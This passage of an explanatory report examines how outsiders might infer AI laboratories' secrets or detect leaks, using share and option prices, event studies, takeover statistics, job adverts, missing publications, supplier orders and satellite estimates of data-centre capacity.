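Nobody has shown that these tests can detect inside knowledge. Nechepurenko planned to combine them into a detector but had not trained it or chosen weights for the components of wallet novelty. Trade records were usually missing for markets with less than about $50,000 of volume, which rules out the smallest release-date contracts. Training examples are also scarce, as Nechepurenko estimates that the public record contains only 10 to 30 high-confidence cases of informed trading over two years, spread across military, corporate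 and regulatory markets.

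## Share and option prices before an announcement

Share price records go back much further than those of prediction-market contracts, and economists have used share prices to guess at secrets since the 1950s. In early 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, wanted to know which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. RAND's engineers would not tell him, so he looked for the answer in share prices.

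### Lithium before the bomb

Alchian listed the likely metals, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and looked up which companies produced them in a government yearbook. A broker gave him the share prices. Shares in Lithium Corporation of America had climbed, while the others had barely moved. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and RAND made him withdraw it two days later. He had picked the right metal. The Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954 was the first US test of a hydrogen bomb fuelled by solid lithium deuteride.

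The memo is lost, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructs the study from prices printed in The Wall Street Journal. The last trading day before the test was 26 February.

| Share or index | Metal | Change from 31 December 1953 to 26 February 1954 | Change over all of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | +73% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | +10% | +64% |
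| American Smelting | Thallium | +2% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | | +5% | +43% |

Within about three weeks of the test, Lithium Corporation had risen another 48%.

Alchian's own account exaggerates how much the share price rose before the test. He recalled a rise from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. In Newhard's data, the price was $5.125 at the end of December and reached $13 only in March 1954, after the test.

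Newhard treats the rise before the test as a possible sign of inside information, because few people knew which fuel the bomb would use. But buyers also had public reasons to buy. Popular Science had suggested lithium as an ingredient in 1952, and Lithium Corporation had reported a large rise in profits in November. On 28 January 1954 The Wall Street Journal called lithium the key to a new, simpler hydrogen bomb and named the company as one of three producers. The shares gained 49% over January, but that figure includes trading after the article, so the daily prices before the 28th matter far more.

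### How an event study works

An event study does with a calculation what Alchian did by eye. It compares a share's return, the percentage change in its price, with the return expected if there had been no event. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard steps:

1. Fix the date of the event and choose an event window, such as the day before the announcement to the day after.
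2. Choose an earlier estimation window, often 120 or 250 trading days, that the event is unlikely to have affected.
3. Use the estimation window to fit the market model: return = a + b × market return + error. Here a is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and b measures how strongly the share follows the market. The error is whatever is left over.
4. For each day in the event window, subtract the return that the model predicts from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
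5. Add up the daily abnormal returns to get the cumulative abnormal return.
6. Divide the total by its standard error, which is the typical size of the daily error multiplied by the square root of the number of days. This gives the test statistic. Chance alone produces a value above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time.

Take an invented share with a = 0.05%, b = 1.2 and a typical daily error of 1.8%.

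| Day | Market return | Share return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.50% | +2.00% | +0.65% | +1.35% |
| 0 (announcement) | −1.00% | +1.00% | −1.15% | +2.15% |
| +1 | +0.20% | +0.10% | +0.29% | −0.19% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 3.31%, with a standard error of 1.8% × √3, or 3.12%. This gives a test statistic of about 1.1, so a gain of more than 3% in three days is well within this share's ordinary variation. Most event studies average many announcements because the standard error of the average shrinks with the square root of their number. Nine announcements with the same average gain would give a statistic of about 3.2.

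A leak would appear in prices in the days before an announcement, but prices often drift before ordinary news too. MacKinlay studied 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large US companies. When earnings beat analysts' forecasts, the shares gained 0.97% more than expected on the day of the announcement. They had already gained 1.00% over the previous 20 trading days.

MacKinlay takes this drift as a sign that the market gradually learns the news. Some of the learning probably came from public sources, since the forecasts dated from the last month of the quarter and companies report their earnings after the quarter ends, which left time for other news to come out. The drift is also less certain than the jump on the announcement day. MacKinlay's standard errors imply a test statistic of about 2.1 for the 20 days together. It falls to about 1.1 with a simpler model that ignores the market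 and predicts a share's return from its past average.

The choice of model also affects the result in Alchian's case. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, used January to July 1953 as the estimation window and tested the rest of that year. With weekly prices and the simpler model, Lithium Corporation's cumulative abnormal return was significant from mid-November, before the profit report, until mid-December, apart from a brief dip.

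Other reasonable choices weakened the result. When Struby ended the estimation window a month earlier, the returns were no longer significant at the 5% level. The market model left only one significant week, although with daily prices it gave a longer run of significant days. Adding data from April to December 1954 to the estimation removed nearly all the significance before the end of March 1954. By then the share followed the market much more closely, with a b of 1.42 instead of 0.42, so its past behaviour was a poor guide to what was normal. Shares in AI companies can easily have the same problem, because their businesses change quickly.

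### Price rises before takeover bids

A buyer usually offers well above the market price for a company, so anyone who hears of a bid early knows which way the share will move. This makes takeovers useful for studying leaks. Since 2008 the UK's financial regulator has published a market cleanliness statistic, the share of takeover announcements that follow an unusual price rise. Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues (2024), in *A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology*, describe how the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now calculates it:

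1. Measure the target company's cumulative abnormal return over the 48 hours before the announcement.
2. Rank it against the same share's 48-hour returns during an earlier 60-day window.
3. Do the same for 500 randomly chosen companies on the London market.
4. Flag the takeover if the target's rank is in the top tenth of the whole group.

The comparison with other companies keeps a market-wide upheaval from looking like a leak. When Rahimi and colleagues applied it to daily prices from 2020 to 2023, it flagged 21 takeovers that the previous method had missed and cleared 11 that the previous method had flagged.

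Because the test flags the top tenth, it would flag about 10% of takeovers even if the targets' prices behaved like other companies'. The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* reports that it flagged 41.1% in 2025. Suppose a share x of the targets had a price rise that chance doesn't explain, and the test caught all of them plus 10% of the rest. Then x + 0.10 × (1 − x) = 0.411, so by this rough estimate x is about 35%.

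Some of those rises have public causes. The FCA acknowledges that analysts or journalists may have correctly guessed the target. White & Case's *FCA finds evidence of unusual trading ahead of 38% of takeover announcements* reports that, by the law firm's own count, 40% of UK offers in 2024 began with a "forced announcement", which followed press speculation or a share price movement. Such announcements raise the statistic almost automatically. If a newspaper reports a possible bid in the morning and the company confirms it in the afternoon, the price rise in between falls inside the 48 hours.

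City AM's *FCA ‘concerned’ over number of takeovers leaked to press* reports that 38% of UK deals between April 2024 and May 2025 leaked to the press, against 31% of 509 deals worldwide. The FCA's test also flagged 38% of UK takeovers in 2024. These totals don't show how many deals were in both groups, so press reports could account for nearly all the early price rises or almost none. A press report may itself come from an insider, who may have talked for tactical reasons. The FCA had opened 33 investigations into potential market abuse since the start of 2020.

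Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Under the method used until 2024, the statistic fell from about 30% in 2009 to about 15% in 2013, and researchers who examined the fall suggested tougher enforcement as a cause. The new method includes trading on the day of the announcement, which raised the figure without any change in traders' behaviour.

The statistic can also miss an insider who buys a month earlier, because it covers only two days, or one whose purchase is too small to move the price. The FCA therefore publishes two other measures. The first is unusually high trading volume, which occurred before 154 of 1,898 price-sensitive announcements in 2025, or 8.1%. The second covers accounts that rarely trade a share but profit by buying or selling it heavily just before news. Such trading made up 5.5% of the activity that the FCA examined before price-sensitive news in 2025, according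 to its *OE-M08*. This measure depends on transaction records that outsiders can't see.

Applied to a single takeover, the price test gives an outsider fairly weak evidence of a leak. Its false-alarm rate is at least 10% and its hit rate is at most 100%, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10. Correct guesses and press reports raise the false-alarm rate, so the true ratio is lower.

### Shares around model releases

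Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ran an event study of 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI from April 2024 to March 2026. They measured each US company's exposure by how closely its shares had moved with growth in AI use on OpenRouter over the previous 13 weeks, then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth.

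A company can count as exposed without making AI models. The most exposed company in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which sells advertising software for mobile apps, while the chipmaker AMD was among the least exposed. The study is therefore about how releases affect AI-related shares in general, and it can't detect someone buying shares in the company about to release a model.

The table shows the extra return of the exposed shares, with the test statistic in brackets. The five-factor version also corrects for characteristics such as company size, profitability and recent price gains.

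| Correction | Days −1 to +1 | Days 0 to +1 | Difference, which is day −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market model | 1.09% (2.2) | 0.68% (1.8) | 0.41% |
| Five factors plus momentum | 0.61% (1.6) | 0.45% (1.5) | 0.16% |

The difference suggests that exposed shares also gained on the day before a release, but Borri and colleagues don't test that day separately. Their figures allow a rough test. Dividing each market-model return by its statistic gives standard errors of 0.49% for the three days and 0.38% for the two. If returns on different days are independent, the standard error for day −1 is √(0.49² − 0.38²), or about 0.31%. The 0.41% gain then has a statistic of about 1.3, and chance would fairly often produce one at least that large. With the five-factor correction, the statistic is about 0.7.

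Borri and colleagues also report that exposed shares drifted upwards over the days before frontier releases, but drifted little before 36 releases by other companies. If the early gain is real, a few insiders probably did not cause it, because each group contained hundreds of companies and their buying could hardly have raised all of those share prices.

Anticipation is a more plausible explanation for the drift. For example, Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash at its developer conference, whose date investors knew in advance. Before other launches, they could follow press reports and traces in software. The drift may also reflect broader enthusiasm for AI, since exposed shares outperformed by 0.34% a week even in weeks without a frontier release.

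Misdated events could also produce a false early gain, because a release dated one day late puts the real reaction on day −1. The calendar uses the research paper's date for DeepSeek's V3 model, which may have been public earlier. But a 0.41% average gain over 29 events adds up to about 12 percentage points, so two misdated releases could account for it only if each had moved the exposed shares by about 6 points more than other shares.

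Overlapping events are another difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash the next day, so any reaction to OpenAI's model also counts as an early gain for Google's. MacKinlay warns that overlapping windows break the usual assumption of independent events, which makes the test statistics less reliable. The study also excludes a well-known reaction because it dates DeepSeek-R1 to its release on 20 January 2025, although its own calendar puts the market's recognition of the model on 27 January.

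A small gain on release day is equally hard to interpret. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects in High-Frequency Event Studies* (Casini and McCloskey, 2024) shows that a narrow window isolates the effect of an announcement only if the surprise is also large compared with everything else that moves prices in the window. Leaks and anticipation shrink the surprise, so a weak reaction may mean that traders already knew the news or that they didn't think it mattered.

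Trading volume can also mislead. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined several pieces of news about AI agents, including one on 24 February 2026. Around that date, trading volume was about twice its normal level both for service companies that such agents might replace and for the comparison companies, so volume alone didn't identify the exposed companies. Prices separated them somewhat better, as shares of companies that relied on maintaining older software did about 2.6 percentage points worse than the others, with a statistic of −1.95.

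### Small news in a large company

The developer's own share price is often a poor signal of a coming release, because many AI models come from companies so large that even an important release barely affects their value. Suppose a release adds $20 billion to the value of a $3 trillion company. The share should rise by 20 / 3,000, or 0.67%. If its ordinary daily noise is 1.8%, the effect of a single release can't be distinguished from it.

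Averaging over n releases cuts the noise to 1.8% / √n. The average gain of 0.67% is twice its standard error when 0.67% = 2 × 1.8% / √n, which gives n = 29. With 29 releases, the test would still succeed only about half the time, because the measured average would fall below the threshold as often as above it. Succeeding four times out of five takes about 57 releases.

These figures assume that the whole gain arrives on one known day. If traders learn a third of the news the day before, the early gain is only 0.22%, and detecting it takes about 262 releases. A three-day window includes more noise, so detecting the full 0.67% takes about 87 releases. A single laboratory would need many years to produce that many important ones.

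Newhard left Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont out of the reconstruction for a similar reason. All three produced possible bomb materials, but they were too large and varied for those materials to affect their share prices much. Lithium Corporation was small, and the bomb made a large difference to its prospects. An insider at an AI laboratory might look for a small listed company about to sign a large contract with the laboratory. If the contract added 10% to that company's value, the move would be more than five times the daily noise in the example above, large enough to notice from a single event.

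### Options and well-timed trades

Insiders can also magnify their gain from a small price move by buying options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose a share costs $100, and an option to buy it at $105 within two weeks costs $1. If the share rises to $112, the option is worth $7. The buyer gains $6, or six times the stake, while someone who bought the share gains 12%.

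A burst of buying in short-dated options is more suggestive of a leak than the same amount spent on shares. But options also attract people with no inside information who are betting on a scheduled event. If everyone expects a launch next week, traders pay more for options because they expect a large move in one direction or the other. A rise in option prices before a known event is normal, so a watcher needs to compare it with the rises before the same company's earlier launches.

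Timing can give stronger evidence when the news is sudden. According to a BBC analysis summarised by Mint, bets on a lower oil price surged on 9 March 2026, 47 minutes before CBS News published an interview in which President Donald Trump suggested that the war with Iran was nearly over. Oil then fell about 25%. On 23 March, a similar surge came 14 minutes before Trump posted about talks with Iran, and oil fell 11%.

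Some stock market traders may also have acted on inside information. On 9 April 2025, before Trump paused a set of tariffs, trading in contracts linked to the stock market jumped to more than 10,000 contracts a minute. The S&P 500 then rose 9.5%, and some traders may have made up to $20 million. Several members of Congress urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. Some analysts told the BBC that the pattern looked like insider trading, while others thought experienced traders might have predicted what Trump would do.

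When trades come only minutes before an announcement, the traders are less likely to have slowly worked out the news from public information. But the BBC found its examples by starting with dramatic announcements and looking back at earlier trading, and oil traders make many large bets during a war. To judge the 47-minute gap, a watcher would need to know how often similar bursts of trading occurred on days when no statement followed. Leaks about a model launch are harder to detect this way, because people may expect the launch for weeks and it usually moves prices far less than 25%.

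### When the laboratory itself is listed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before then, anyone who wanted to trade on a secret about the company had to do so indirectly, such as through a prediction market or the shares of a much larger investor in Anthropic. An employee who knows about a strong new model can now buy Anthropic's own shares, and outsiders can watch the share price every trading day.

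Dilution is still a problem when the laboratory itself is listed. If a listed laboratory is worth $1.5 trillion and a release adds $20 billion, its share price should rise by 1.3%, twice as much as in the earlier example. But newly listed shares often swing widely, and if the daily noise is 4%, it would still take about 36 releases to see the effect. Listing makes very large secrets easier to detect, but not ordinary launches.

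The event study also lacks a baseline. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% on 30 November, before its cryptography papers appeared, but by then they had only five full close-to-close daily returns for estimating the market model's a and b. A standard 120-day estimation window will not be available until about mid-May 2027.

For cases like this, MacKinlay describes a substitute that researchers have used to study newly listed shares. It sets a to 0 and b to 1, so the abnormal return is the share's return minus the market's. This would be a crude estimate for Anthropic, whose shares may react to market movements far more strongly than the average company's. But the choice of values hardly matters for a rise of 15%, because no plausible value of b would explain it unless the whole market had also jumped.

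The time of the rise matters much more than the model. Only purchases made before Reuters reported the coming announcement that day could point to an earlier leak, and daily prices can't separate those purchases from later ones. A watcher would need prices at five-minute intervals, like those the FCA uses for takeovers, and would have to allow for rumours already circulating for days.

Even a clear early rise in Anthropic's shares would not reveal what had leaked. Alchian could name the metal because each candidate had its own producer, and only one producer's shares had soared. Anthropic's shares respond to new models, research results, revenue and news about competitors. To tell these apart, a watcher has to check other prices that only one kind of secret should move. For example, a leak about broken encryption might also push down bitcoin, which fell in December 2026, while a leak about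 a better coding model should not.

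## Hiring, publications and supplier orders

A company's job adverts often show more about what its staff are working on than its share price does, because applicants need to know what they would be building. Laboratories also buy chips, buildings and electricity from other companies, which report large orders to investors and apply for permits. These signals change over months or years, so they rarely help predict a release date, but they can give early evidence of a new product or site, or of more computing power.

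### Job adverts

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the roles that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. They published the study with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Fifteen of OpenAI's adverts concerned a consumer device. The company wanted an engineer to build imaging systems for a portable, battery-powered product and a researcher to make AI models run on the device itself. Another advert mentioned custom chips.

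Denain and Hutcheson inferred from the job adverts that OpenAI was working on something like a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. The public already knew that OpenAI was working on hardware, so the adverts added details. They do not prove that any one device will have all these features, because the company may have been hiring for several prototypes.

Job adverts are more reliable about locations, since applicants have to know where they would work. In April 2026 Anthropic advertised jobs in London and Sydney negotiating data-centre deals, as Data Center Dynamics first reported in *Anthropic seeks data center leasing deals in Europe and Australia* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US*, the London job covered several countries, including Germany, France and Ireland. The adverts showed which regions interested Anthropic,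 but not where it would rent space.

Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found a DeepSeek advert for a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. The advert is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek had computers there or planned to, though it does not show how many.

A job advert can precede a product by years. In January 2025 The Decoder reported that OpenAI was looking for engineers to work on robot gearboxes and motors, although it had disbanded its robotics team by 2021. Fourteen months later, Denain and Hutcheson found that OpenAI was still advertising seven robotics jobs. eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* describes a later public campaign to recruit people to work on robots that would first assist skilled workers. The early adverts correctly showed the direction of the work but not when a robot would be ready.

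### A baseline for hiring

Large laboratories advertise hundreds of jobs at any time, so a watcher needs to know what their ordinary hiring looks like. Building a baseline takes four steps:

1. Save the company's adverts every day, because companies delete them when they fill or cancel a job.
2. Sort the adverts by type of work, such as research, sales, chips or robotics.
3. Calculate each type's share of the adverts that first appeared that month.
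4. Compare that share with the company's earlier months and with other laboratories.

Shares of open roles are more useful than counts when a company is growing fast, but they can also mislead. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related jobs rose in a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. When a company adds that many sales jobs, the share of research jobs falls even if it is recruiting as many researchers as before. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but this is not evidence that either company had cut its research.

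Denain and Hutcheson also counted 21 adverts for OpenAI's chip project, about 3% of the company's total, so it had roughly 700 open roles. If 1% of the adverts at a company of that size usually concern hardware, a watcher would expect seven. The chance of seeing 15 or more would be about 0.6% if the company posted each advert independently. The real chance is higher, because a manager setting up a team may post ten adverts on the same day.

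A watcher who checks every team will also find some unusual numbers by chance. *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from the small job-tracking service FirstIn, listed 33 teams hiring at OpenAI in August 2026. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag one or two of them in a typical month even if nothing had changed. Some of OpenAI's adverts had also been open for two to three years, so the baseline should use new adverts. Even a new advert does not indicate how many people the company will hire, because one advert may lead to ten hires or none.

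### Adverts and company performance

Economists have tested whether job adverts predict company performance. Gutiérrez, Lourie and colleagues (2020), in *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, used adverts from the websites of more than 14,000 public and private companies, according to IR Magazine's *Do investors look at job postings?*. To study share prices, they compared the number of active adverts each day with the number the day before. This part covered 2,255 listed companies from August 2007 to December 2016, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Savvy Investors Look to Job Postings to Predict a Company's Performance* (2020). It included more than 2.8 million daily observations, or about five years of trading for the average company.

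LinkUp's *The Market Reaction to Job Listing Data* cites research in which an increase in job adverts was associated with faster growth over the following year in staff, sales, earnings, and selling and administrative costs. LinkUp sells such data and so has an interest in the finding, but it quotes the researchers directly.

The link was stronger when a company was probably expanding and not just replacing people who had left. Share prices also tended to rise when the number of job adverts rose, especially for companies that were probably expanding or that needed relatively little labour.

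With 2.8 million observations, even a tiny effect can pass a statistical test. If the observations were independent, a correlation of about 0.0012 between adverts and share prices would be significant at the 5% level, though useless for predicting any single company's price. The study also measured hiring in general, so an advert for a sales manager counted as much as one for a chip designer. It is good evidence that adverts contain information about a company's growth, but it did not test whether they reveal secret projects.

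### Where hiring misled

A lack of job adverts is weak evidence that a company has no project. In March 2026 Denain and Hutcheson correctly found no chip-design jobs at Anthropic and described it as a company that was not developing its own chips. On 10 April Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (2026) cited three people who said Anthropic was considering making its own chips, and one who said it had not yet put together a team. On 5 August Anthropic confirmed the project while advertising for chip engineers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*.

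By August Anthropic had also hired Clive Chan, who had helped build OpenAI's chip programme. Staff moves can reveal a project because specialists often list their jobs on sites such as LinkedIn, and a company has few reasons to recruit someone with rare skills it does not need. The Next Web took Chan's move as a sign that Anthropic had gone from exploring a chip project to working on one.

However, a company that only buys chips also needs people who understand them, to negotiate with suppliers and adapt its software. That explanation was less likely for Anthropic because Reuters had already reported its interest in making its own chips, and The Next Web drew its conclusion on the day Anthropic confirmed the project. To measure how much such a hire reveals, a watcher would have to count the chip specialists who joined other laboratories that never built a chip. Departures are even harder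 to interpret, since a company may announce that it dismissed someone for mishandling information without revealing what the information was.

Job adverts can also make a laboratory look further ahead than it is. In May 2026 OpenAI advertised a job paying up to $445,000 a year for a researcher to work on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains better versions of itself. According to Mint's *OpenAI will pay ₹3.7 crore to worry about a problem*, the company wrote that the work involved "problems that might exist in the future, but might not exist now", so the job's subject alone did not show that OpenAI already had such a system. The researcher might also track how much of the technical staff's work AI could do. OpenAI evidently thought this worth measuring, but the advert gave no measurements.

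### Missing publications

Sometimes the signal is that researchers stop publishing. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. Early in 1942 he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response in the journals, and leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

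Flyorov was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on uranium, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, a little over three years after the letter. Soviet spies had already obtained British plans for a bomb by the time of the letter, so Stalin did not have to rely on the missing papers.

The lack of fission papers was strong evidence because physicists had published about a hundred in 1939 alone. If a reader expects λ papers in a period and they appear independently, the chance of finding none is e^−λ, which is 0.7% for five expected papers and 37% for one. The war was a possible innocent explanation, since many physicists had moved to other military work such as radar, but it did not explain well why one promising subject had disappeared so completely.

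Today's laboratories provide a much worse baseline because they publish selectively even when they have no particular secret. Suppose a laboratory normally publishes 80% of its results in some field, but only 10% of those it considers sensitive. A missing paper is then 90% / 20%, or 4.5 times, as probable if the result is sensitive. If the laboratory normally publishes only 15% of its results, the ratio drops to 90% / 85%, or 1.06, and a missing paper is almost no evidence that the result is sensitive.

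Total paper counts are hard to use too. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It found 1,425 papers from 163 industry institutions and 4,851 from 611 academic ones, or about nine per industry institution and eight per academic one. The standard deviation in industry was 29 papers, more than three times the average, so a few very active publishers account for much of the industry total. Google and Microsoft had the most papers of any institution. A stricter publication policy at Google alone could therefore make industry research appear to shrink.

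A fall in publications can also come from a change in where researchers publish. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded work grew from 0.6% of papers at top AI conferences in 1998 to 9% in 2022, but declined after 2020. The paper warns that the decline doesn't necessarily mean companies were doing less AI research. They may have posted more work online without peer review, a habit the pandemic encouraged, or spent less on conferences. Someone who counted only conference papers could have mistaken either change for new secrecy.

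A laboratory that publishes in a field may still be withholding results there. Anthropic published its cryptography papers five days before it and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses they had found in encryption already in use. Anyone watching for a drop in Anthropic's cryptography papers that week would have seen an increase.

A publication gap is more informative when it involves particular researchers. If several people who published on one method every few months stop at once while staying at the same company, their earlier papers give a reader a baseline much like Flyorov's. But they may have moved to product work, or their employer may have started withholding all papers on the subject. The gap also can't be used to predict a release date, because a project can stay secret for years or fail.

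### The Broadcom order

Suppliers often disclose their customers' plans because their own investors want to know about future sales. On 4 September 2025, Hock Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom, told analysts that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of AI equipment. Reuters' *Broadcom sees strong AI growth for fiscal 2026 on new customer addition* (2025) reported that the customer was unnamed. Constellation Research's *Broadcom delivers a strong Q3, cites custom AI chips, networking, VMware* quotes Tan describing the order as "AI racks based on our XPUs". XPU is Broadcom's term for a custom AI chip.

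On the same day, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI would start producing its own chip with Broadcom in 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI set to start mass production of its own AI chips*. Many people connected the two stories. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI widely thought to be Broadcom's mystery $10 billion custom AI processor* called the link a rumour, while The Decoder's *OpenAI to mass-produce custom AI chips with Broadcom* said several sources had confirmed it.

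The attribution began to look wrong on 13 October, when OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of equipment built around chips designed by OpenAI. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, appeared on television that day with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Kawwas said he would love a $10 billion order from Brockman, but "He has not given me that PO [purchase order] yet" (CNBC, 2025).

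The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* acknowledged that the site's writers had assumed in September that the customer was OpenAI. It also noted that Kawwas had not directly answered the question, although most people took his remark as a denial. On 11 December, 14 weeks after first mentioning the order, Tan named the customer as Anthropic. Anthropic had ordered racks of Google's Ironwood chips, which Broadcom helps make, and had since ordered another $11 billion of equipment for delivery in late 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*.

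The mistake was convincing because OpenAI really was developing a chip with Broadcom, and people treated evidence of that project as evidence of the order. The sources behind the press reports may have known about the project without having seen the order. Broadcom's three existing customers for custom chips were Google, Meta and ByteDance, so people naturally looked for another company designing its own. Few people considered Anthropic, which was buying a chip that Google had designed.

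Even without the customer's name, the size of the order made it possible to estimate how much power the equipment would draw. The Next Platform estimated that 10 gigawatts of Broadcom equipment would cost OpenAI $160 billion to $200 billion, or $16 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, $10 billion would buy equipment that draws about 0.5 to 0.6 gigawatts. The estimate is rough because Google's chips may cost more or less than OpenAI's.

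Later disclosures gave outsiders more notice. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a Broadcom filing that described 3.5 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic from 2027, more than eight months away. Anthropic's use of the expanded capacity depended on its continued commercial success. An order shows what a company expects to need, but it can be reduced, delayed or used for a different purpose.

### Measuring data centres from above

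Chips need a building and a power supply, which a laboratory can hardly hide when they are large enough. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate the capacity of AI data centres from public evidence:

1. Find a possible site through news reports, company statements, satellite pictures or social media.
2. Look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.
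3. Check local permits, which may give the number and power of the generators.
4. Identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove.
5. Divide that heat by an allowance for lighting and power supplies, to get the power available to the computers.
6. Estimate the number and type of chips from that power, using what the owner is likely to have bought about three months earlier.

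Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts. The figures differ by less than 1%, but Epoch AI could check its estimates directly against a known cooling capacity in only two cases.

Its general error is larger, and in theory the real cooling capacity could be twice the estimate or half of it. Where the researchers had another figure to compare, such as one derived from a known number of chips, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. They had adjusted the model to fit those figures, so it may do worse on new sites. Epoch AI also calculates that an estimate will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power 80% of the time. For an estimate of 200 megawatts, that range is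 about 143 to 280 megawatts.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another causes much bigger errors. Epoch AI first estimated the capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

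A site's power is also a poor guide to its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of power for its computers and the computing capacity of 199,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip used as a unit of comparison. By the third quarter of 2028, it projects 395 megawatts and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s. Power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity would more than quadruple, because newer chips do more work per watt. A capacity estimate that assumed the wrong generation of chip could therefore be badly wrong even if the power figure were exact.

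Satellite pictures usually give more warning of a data centre's size and timing than job adverts. They show when builders clear land, finish roofs and install cooling, and construction can take a year or more. Epoch AI includes planned sites only after construction has started, so most of its forecasts cover only the next two or three years. Forecasts based on a visible building site can still be wrong because work may stop. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

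Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. Epoch estimated that by 3 December 2026 the database contained 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. A laboratory could therefore add a lot of capacity at sites outside the database, and a watcher would think its growth had paused.

The work is also hard for others to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method without explaining in detail how to analyse the images. The research company SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it privately.

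### What outsiders can see of a training run

Researchers who want countries to agree limits on AI have studied how well outsiders could find a secret training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how a data centre's visible features change as it gets smaller. Its estimates use the H100 as the unit.

| Computing capacity | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from outside |
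|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machines | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 MW | Air-cooled machines on the roof or ground | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The change at around 10 megawatts also appeared in a test of a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

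Electricity records have a similar limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which a grid operator could hardly overlook. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. The United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which drew up to 500 megawatts. Investigators can therefore use high, steady consumption to find sites to check, but only some of those sites will be AI data centres.

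More computing will also fit within the visible limit over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 2.6 times as much computing after two years, and more than ten times as much after five.

Supplier records can reveal chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China. Ownership does not reveal location, and Epoch AI had linked only 15% of the chips to particular facilities. That share counts chips, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 46% estimate for December 2026, which measures computing capacity.

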